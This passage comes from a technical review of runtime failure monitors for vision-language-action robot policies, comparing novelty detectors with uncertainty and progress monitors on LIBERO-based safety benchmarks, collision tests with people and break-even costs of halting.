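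Success rates on LIBERO are a poor measure of such side effects. Objects in the original benchmark rarely collide with the arm, according to *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a safety layer for VLAs. *VLSA* introduces a version called SafeLIBERO, which measures the share of collision-free episodes separately from task success. LIBERO-Plus, the source of most of the novelty figures, alters the original LIBERO tasks.

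Two newer benchmarks combine safety with visual change. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 base scenarios with adjustable scenes, instructions and visual input. It adds up each rollout's safety cost and the time the robot spends at risk, to distinguish a policy that avoids danger from one that was lucky. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) combines disturbed images with physical hazards and people close to the robot. Researchers could use rollouts from these benchmarks to test whether novelty detectors flag unsafe successes more often than safe ones. Römer and colleagues labelled their rollouts only as successes or failures, so their results can't be used to test this.

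Song and colleagues scored collisions under a visual change, counting a trial as successful only if the robot also avoided the person and anything the person was holding. With the nature-scene backdrop, π0.5 had no collisions in 20 trials of the waste-sorting task. The person gets in the robot's way about twice per trial, so those trials included roughly 40 encounters. That is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be several percent per encounter.

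They also tested the same policy with two people at the table instead of one. The robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 encounters. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurred in the training data. The success rate was 65%, the same as with one person, so it did not reflect the new hazard.

A novelty detector might not have helped much there. The second person was at the table throughout, so the detector could well have flagged every trial from the start, including the 13 successful ones, without singling out the two dangerous moments. Its response to a hand also depends on its training data. If the demonstrations always include a person, a hand may not raise the score even when it is in danger. An alarm when a hand appears is sensible if the demonstrations never include people, and Song and colleagues found that policies trained without people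 collided with them more often. But the hand triggers no additional alarm if a new lamp has already pushed the score above the threshold.

Fragile objects pose a similar problem, because the detector can rate a glass and a plastic cup as equally new. A sensor that detects people or measures contact force would respond to the hazard directly.

Counting side effects as failures would make some false alarms correct, but probably not most. If 5% of the successful rollouts under changed lighting damaged something, that would be 3 of 60. A detector that flagged those 3 at the same rate as other successes would catch about 2, and the other 41 of its 43 alarms on successful rollouts would still be false.

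### Using novelty without halting

The robot could slow down instead of stopping when the scene looks unfamiliar. A slower arm hits things with less force and gives people and other monitors more time to react. Halving the speed from the start of every flagged rollout would add roughly 15 to 45 minutes of robot time per 100 rollouts, but no operator time. This estimate assumes real rollouts of 11 to 33 seconds and RND-OE's alarm rates under changed lighting. None of the monitor comparisons discussed so far tested this approach. Slowing down wouldn't correct a wrong reach, and a policy trained on demonstrations at normal speed might behave worse at half speed.

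A novelty alarm could also start a check that needs more computation, as in FIDeL, which calls a vision-language model only after its novelty detector finds something unusual. FIDeL works to some extent, but its tests don't show how much computation the novelty stage saves. Under changed lighting, a detector like RND-OE would start the check in about 83 of 100 rollouts, so most of the saving would disappear. In familiar scenes it would start the check less often, but would also leave many failures unchecked. A fast monitor such as VFD, which adds 89 milliseconds per action chunk, is simpler to run every time.

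Requiring a second signal is the best-tested way to use novelty at runtime. FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) halts only if both novelty and action entropy are high, and it raised somewhat fewer false alarms than action entropy alone. However, the alarm has to wait for the later signal, so an early novelty warning saves no time if action entropy only rises halfway through a rollout.

Novelty could also help engineers decide where to collect new demonstrations. False alarms cost less here because nobody has to interrupt the robot. Römer and colleagues tested a related idea in 2026. They computed visual features for a pool of possible starting scenes and repeatedly chose the scene farthest from those already chosen. They compared this with random choice and with a method that uses VFD to favour tasks and scenes on which two copies of the policy disagree. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged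 over the last three rounds of training:

| Benchmark and policy | Random choice | Visual diversity | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, small policy | 46.3 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| LIBERO-Long, SmolVLA | 52.6 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| LIBERO-Long, X-VLA | 45.1 | 49.0 | 52.9 |
| LIBERO-Long, FastWAM | 64.8 | 63.9 | 74.8 |

Compared with random choice, choosing by visual diversity changed the success rate by −1 to +5 points, and choosing by VFD raised it by 8 to 14 points. On the real robot, VFD did best, followed by random choice and then visual diversity.

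VFD had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers tried several settings for how strongly it should favour uncertain tasks and reported the best one. But with SmolVLA, even the worst setting reached 58.0% in the final round. Most of VFD's benefit came from its choice of tasks. Choosing tasks at random lowered SmolVLA's success rate by 11.1 points, while choosing starting scenes at random within each task lowered it by 3.4.

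The visual-diversity method also differs from a novelty detector in that it measures distance from scenes already chosen rather than from the training data. The experiment did not vary lighting or backgrounds, so it does not show whether novelty scores could identify the lamps or tablecloths with which a policy most needs new demonstrations.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often the policy fails after a particular change and how much a missed failure costs. Suppose an engineer has to choose between RND-OE and VFD, and every halt on a failing rollout prevents the failure. RND-OE catches more failures but also causes more halts. Dividing the extra halts by the extra failures caught gives the break-even point, which is how many times more a failure has to cost than a halt before RND-OE is the better choice. Per 100 rollouts:

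| Condition | Policy success | Extra failures caught | Extra halts | Break-even cost of a failure, in halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects on a real table | 56% | 17 | 43 | 2.6 |
| New objects on a real table | 95% | 1.9 | 47 | about 25 |
| Changed lighting, simulated | 60% | 2.4 | 25 | 10 |
| Changed lighting, simulated | 95% | 0.3 | 35 | about 120 |

The rows for 95% success are hypothetical and assume the monitors' rates stay the same. On the real table with the measured policy, RND-OE is worth its extra halts even if a failure is only three times as bad as a halt. Under changed lighting with a strong policy, a failure would have to be about 120 times as bad as a halt. If failures are that bad, checking every rollout by hand may be the better choice.

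Both sides can therefore be right about different robots. A team has little reason to halt a towel-folding robot for a new lamp if its policy is robust, but much more reason to halt a robot for new objects if its policy often fails around them and its other monitor misses many of those failures.

A further point of disagreement is whether another monitor catches confident errors, in which the policy steadily does the wrong thing. VFD missed 40% of the failures on the real table. RND-OE missed only 2%, so it must have flagged at least 95% of the failures that VFD missed. It could therefore serve as a second line of defence, but not a very selective one. When VFD raised no alarm, about 27% of rollouts still failed. Among those that RND-OE then flagged, the share was somewhere between 33% and 40%, depending on how far the two monitors' false alarms overlapped. (The study reports the monitors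 separately, so only this range can be calculated from their average rates.)

A monitor of task progress, such as the vision-language model in Sentinel, might raise fewer false alarms while catching the same errors, though perhaps too late to prevent them. To decide whether a particular robot needs the novelty alarm, an engineer could run all three monitors passively on the same rollouts and count the failures that only the novelty detector flagged. If there are few, dropping the alarm loses little; otherwise, the engineer has to weigh them against the successful rollouts the alarm would interrupt.
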